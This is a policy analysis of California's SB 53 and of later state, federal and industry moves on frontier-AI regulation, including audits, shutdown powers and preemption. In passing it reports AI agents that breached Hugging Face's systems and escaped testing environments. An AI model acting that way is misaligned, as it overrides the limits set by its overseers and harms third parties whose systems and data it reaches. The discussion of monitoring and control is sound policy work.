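People who see disclosure as a first step expect it to change politics gradually. They think legislators will learn from companies' reports where the dangers are, agencies that read the reports will hire people who understand AI, and voters who hear about failures will ask for stronger rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American regulation of advanced AI.

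The opposite view is that disclosure replaces stronger rules, because legislatures have little time and limited appetite for a fight with a rich industry. After passing a law on frontier AI, legislators can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and companies can answer new proposals by pointing to the documents they already publish. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) presented SB 53 as a law that traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. On this view, supporters of those provisions got disclosure instead and may not get another chance.

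If disclosure is a first step toward stronger rules, later laws would likely add duties to it. If it is a substitute for them, later laws would likely copy the weaker model, and companies would cite it when they resist anything stronger. What states did before July 2026 is better evidence than what they did afterward, because any rule that followed the Hugging Face attack that summer may have been prompted more by the attack than by SB 53.

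| Step | Date | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Signed December 2025 | Drops a ban on releasing dangerous models, but sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's | Large developers, from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Requires annual independent audits from 2028 | Large developers |
| OpenAI's request | August 2026 | Asks California to extend SB 53 to models in training | Nobody |
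| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Set standards and a registry for AI auditors | Auditors |
| Newsom's executive order | 18 September 2026 | Speeds up the auditor laws and orders a study of stronger rules | State agencies |
| Panel's recommendations | 18 November 2026 | Propose audits, safety standards and shutdown powers | Nobody yet |

None of the steps California has taken since the attack puts a new duty on a frontier developer.

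### New York and Illinois

New York offers the best evidence that disclosure can replace stronger rules. Its legislature passed a much tougher version of the RAISE Act months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban on releasing the riskiest models and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations by 90%, to $3 million. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the RAISE Act as building on SB 53, as Hochul's office did, but only the amended version came after the California law. By then, a governor who wanted a milder law could point to one that a large Democratic state had already adopted.

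Hochul might have vetoed the original bill if SB 53 hadn't existed, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. President Trump had also just ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. The amended act is still a little stronger than SB 53, with a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. So the California law probably weakened New York's, but it may also have given Hochul a version she was willing to sign.

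The Illinois law is evidence that disclosure rules can lead to stronger ones. SB 315 uses the same basic model as California's law but adds the independent audits that California had removed. KTVU calls it the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. The legislature normally ends its regular session in late May, so it almost certainly settled on audits before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the July attack.

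The first-step thesis predicts this, although SB 53 can't have supplied much of the evidence, because it had been in force for only five months and California had published no summary of incidents. Illinois seems to have borrowed SB 53's structure, and its legislators already knew what critics thought that law lacked. A company that opposed audits could no longer object to the whole idea of a state frontier AI law, so it had to make a narrower argument.

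### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, when developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The monitoring requirement goes beyond disclosure because developers would have to monitor their models whether or not they had promised to.

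The attack clearly prompted OpenAI's proposal. Its definition fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face fairly closely, and Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier. But because SB 53 was already law, OpenAI could propose an amendment to a law with existing definitions, a much smaller request of a legislature than a new system of regulation.

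OpenAI describes its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become the national standard. This resembles the thesis that disclosure is a first step toward stronger rules, except that the company would choose the steps. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of having supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

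*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a less generous interpretation from Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared. He argued that expensive monitoring could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom in 2025 that young companies often can't afford compliance costs. The objection would be much weaker if the amendment applied only to developers with revenue above 500 million dollars, as most of SB 53's duties do, because it would then spare the start-ups Kimura has in mind.

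The request came in the last days of the legislative session. In November, the panel was still recommending changes to SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline, so OpenAI's support was not enough to get the act rewritten before the session ended.

### Auditors without compulsory customers

The two auditor laws that Newsom signed in September set rules for AI auditors but don't require developers to hire them. AB 1405 regulates auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, they must register with the state from 2029, may not review their own earlier work, and must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations.

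A company that hires one of these organizations may get some help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by its model, SB 813 makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that judges may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Critics of disclosure worry that a voluntary check could become a legal shield in this way. The final wording is fairly weak, though. The version introduced in early 2025 would have given certified developers a defense against injury claims. An audit can also hurt the company that paid for it. AB 1405 requires an audit report to cover deficiencies and how to fix them, so an injured person who obtained one might find a warning that the company had ignored.

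Both bills were already before the Legislature in 2025, so neither SB 53 nor the attack explains where these laws came from. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that lawmakers had increasingly agreed over several years that companies should test AI before release. The incidents seem mainly to have affected the pace. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year, and the state must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027.

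It makes sense to set standards for auditors before requiring companies to hire them. If the requirement came first, companies would hire whoever was available. But California could stop after setting the standards, in which case auditors would be well regulated but the least careful companies might never hire one.

### What the incidents changed in California

Newsom's order of 18 September is the clearest case of an incident driving policy. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes the order to alarm over rogue AI and notes that it revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one.

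The experts answered in two months. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying an Anadolu Agency report, explains how the shutdown power would work. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Their order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order when the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate what had happened.

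The panel also wanted licensed auditors to test models throughout development and give the state their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters, the state could revoke an auditor's license and might itself assign auditors to companies. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit that use.

Many of these ideas, including audits and protection for contractors, had been in SB 1047 or earlier versions of SB 53. Their return is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the substitute thesis, that passing a weak law ends the debate over stronger rules. The audits deleted from SB 53 would not have begun until 2030, and the panel's version could start sooner.

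But disclosure under SB 53 deserves only part of the credit. Newsom's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), connects the recommendations to the recent escapes from testing environments. The public learned about those escapes because Hugging Face noticed an intruder and because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta chose to speak about them. Cal OES helped prepare the recommendations, but nobody has said that it drew on confidential reports.

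Public demand also came before the incidents. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring of 2026, roughly three out of four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative on overseeing frontier AI companies. SB 53 had been in force for only weeks by then, so the law can hardly have created this demand, and it evidently hadn't satisfied it.

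The law's most visible contribution was to set up a system that could later be amended. California already had an agency that received reports, definitions that could be revised and a deadline that could be shortened. The panel needed only two months to list its amendments.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could still make disclosure a substitute for stronger rules by passing a law that bars states from requiring more than disclosure. Overriding state law in this way is called preemption, and a president can't do it alone.

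Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts early federal attempts to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

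A Utah bill shows how little regulation the White House was prepared to accept. Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and giving whistleblowers a right to sue. It was a disclosure bill much like SB 53, but it also required a child-protection plan for popular chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed", and that the bill died in the senate. The White House would have had little reason to fight the bill if disclosure were a harmless way for the industry and its allies to avoid real rules.

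Colorado better supports the view that disclosure rules replace rules about conduct. In 2024, the state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, an everyday harm that SB 53 does not cover. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the state rewrote the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the new law as based on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

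Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that offered a federal standard in exchange for limits on the states. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed its three-year freeze. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

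That clause would have frozen state law in the areas where California and Illinois were adding to it. The clause didn't mention emergency shutdowns or limits on AI-led research, so a court might have let California keep those powers while striking down a new audit requirement. On 19 November, Trahan proposed replacing the clause with a federal floor, which would let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

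As of 2 December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a weak national standard less likely to pass, but Trump can veto a strong one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. The courts may threaten California's laws more than Congress does. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) warns that the Justice Department's task force is targeting those laws and that any binding safety requirement would face federal opposition.

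#### The White House accord

The federal alternative is voluntary. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed an accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can sue a company for breaking it. If a company chose to write the same commitments into its SB 53 framework, California's Attorney General could enforce them.

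The accord may be a better example than SB 53 of a substitute for stronger rules, because it lets a president say that the companies have acted without a law. It did not have that effect in Sacramento, where Newsom attacked it for leaving the companies to police themselves. Becerra promised verification in place of "pinky promises", as quoted in *What they are saying* (2026), a page of endorsements from the governor's office.

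Even the lawmakers who wrote the state laws see some use for a voluntary agreement. On 4 September, Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They said the pact should not replace legislation, and that they were asking because AI was advancing faster than governments could act.

### The case for stopping at disclosure

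In *Regulating the Frontier*, the American Enterprise Institute prefers mandated transparency because the technology changes so quickly. The same reason counts against much of what California is now considering. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, raised a related concern about audits at a panel on 1 December. He said lawmakers first had to decide what an audit would measure and which standard the company should meet. He has a point, since financial auditors can consult accounting rules, but no comparable rules yet exist for judging whether a model is safe. The state panel's answer is to have California set minimum standards and let licensed auditors turn them into tests, which would be easier to update than a statute, though someone would still have to write the standards.

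Schruers also objects to conflicting state laws, which he says burden small businesses most. His association estimates that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, as do his examples of age checks and differing definitions of AI products. Rules for the few developers training enormous models would directly cost small businesses very little.

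That reply becomes weaker if the rules apply to more companies. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, welcomed the panel's proposal to count companies as large developers if they invest heavily in AI research, whatever their revenue. This would close a gap, because a company with no product could still build a dangerous model. It would also cover some younger companies that SB 53 now mostly does not.

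Some people who want oversight have a different doubt. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations often do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements would prevent companies from testing just for show. Both could be right about different companies. Illinois will have no compulsory audits to learn from until 2028.

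### What each group wants next

Advocates focused on accountability and those focused on outcomes still both support independent auditors. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project praised the panel for proposing mandatory evaluators inside the companies. Bauer-Kahan wants auditors because the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", as she said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

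Bauer-Kahan and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists share a concern about who pays evaluators. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they were careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. Siegel-Singh compared this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said he was encouraged by the panel's work on independent evaluation, though that falls short of accepting an auditor the company didn't choose.

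The shutdown power could satisfy both groups too. It would let officials act before a disaster, while the developer would get a hearing and Cal OES would record what went wrong. People who care about fair procedure might still object that the hearing comes after the order, but officials couldn't wait for a hearing if a model were attacking a hospital.

Limits on AI-led development divide them more. The proposed cap would restrict the share of computing power a company may use for AI research done by AI. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin treats such limits as urgent because he thinks AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027. He wants rules in place within three to six months, or nine at most. Someone who shares his forecast will regard almost any other demand as less important.

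The cap also has some appeal on accountability grounds. Under a hypothetical 10 percent cap, an auditor could measure a company's use, and the Attorney General could prove a breach without arguing about what counts as reasonable care. California would need to know how companies use their computing power before choosing a sensible number. The panel's proposed disclosure rule would supply that information, so disclosure would be a first step toward this particular limit.

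But a cap does nothing for people AI has already harmed. None of the recommendations CalMatters lists would give them a new right to sue, and the report doesn't address discrimination, lost jobs or harm to children. It argues that auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risks will make it easier to test for other harms. Advocates who backed SB 53 for accountability have heard a similar promise before. Nationally, the business group Leadership Now Project has called for liability rules alongside incident reporting and a power to halt dangerous models, so one bill can still cover both agendas.

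Disclosure rules and liability compete more directly for legislators' time. A legislature could probably agree on auditors and wider incident reporting in its first few months, whereas a liability bill would draw in trial lawyers, insurers and companies that use AI. Advocates focused on outcomes therefore have a reason to leave remedies for later, while those focused on accountability have a reason to doubt that the legislature would return to them.

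### The new session in Sacramento

None of the panel's proposals is law. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) explains that every pending bill died when the old session ended on 30 November. The new Legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December to organize, and legislators can introduce bills from that day. It then breaks until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office.

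Newsom has tried to speed up the legislation. In late November, he said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He thought waiting for the new administration would delay it by five or six months. On 1 December, he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) identifies two relevant proposals, a bill by Senator Josh Becker on the pace of AI development and one by Senator McNerney on safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

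An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, well after the date that worries Wiblin. Legislators could avoid the delay with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both. A law passed in a special session could also take effect sooner, but Becerra would probably have to call the session, and by 2 December his spokesperson had not said whether he would.
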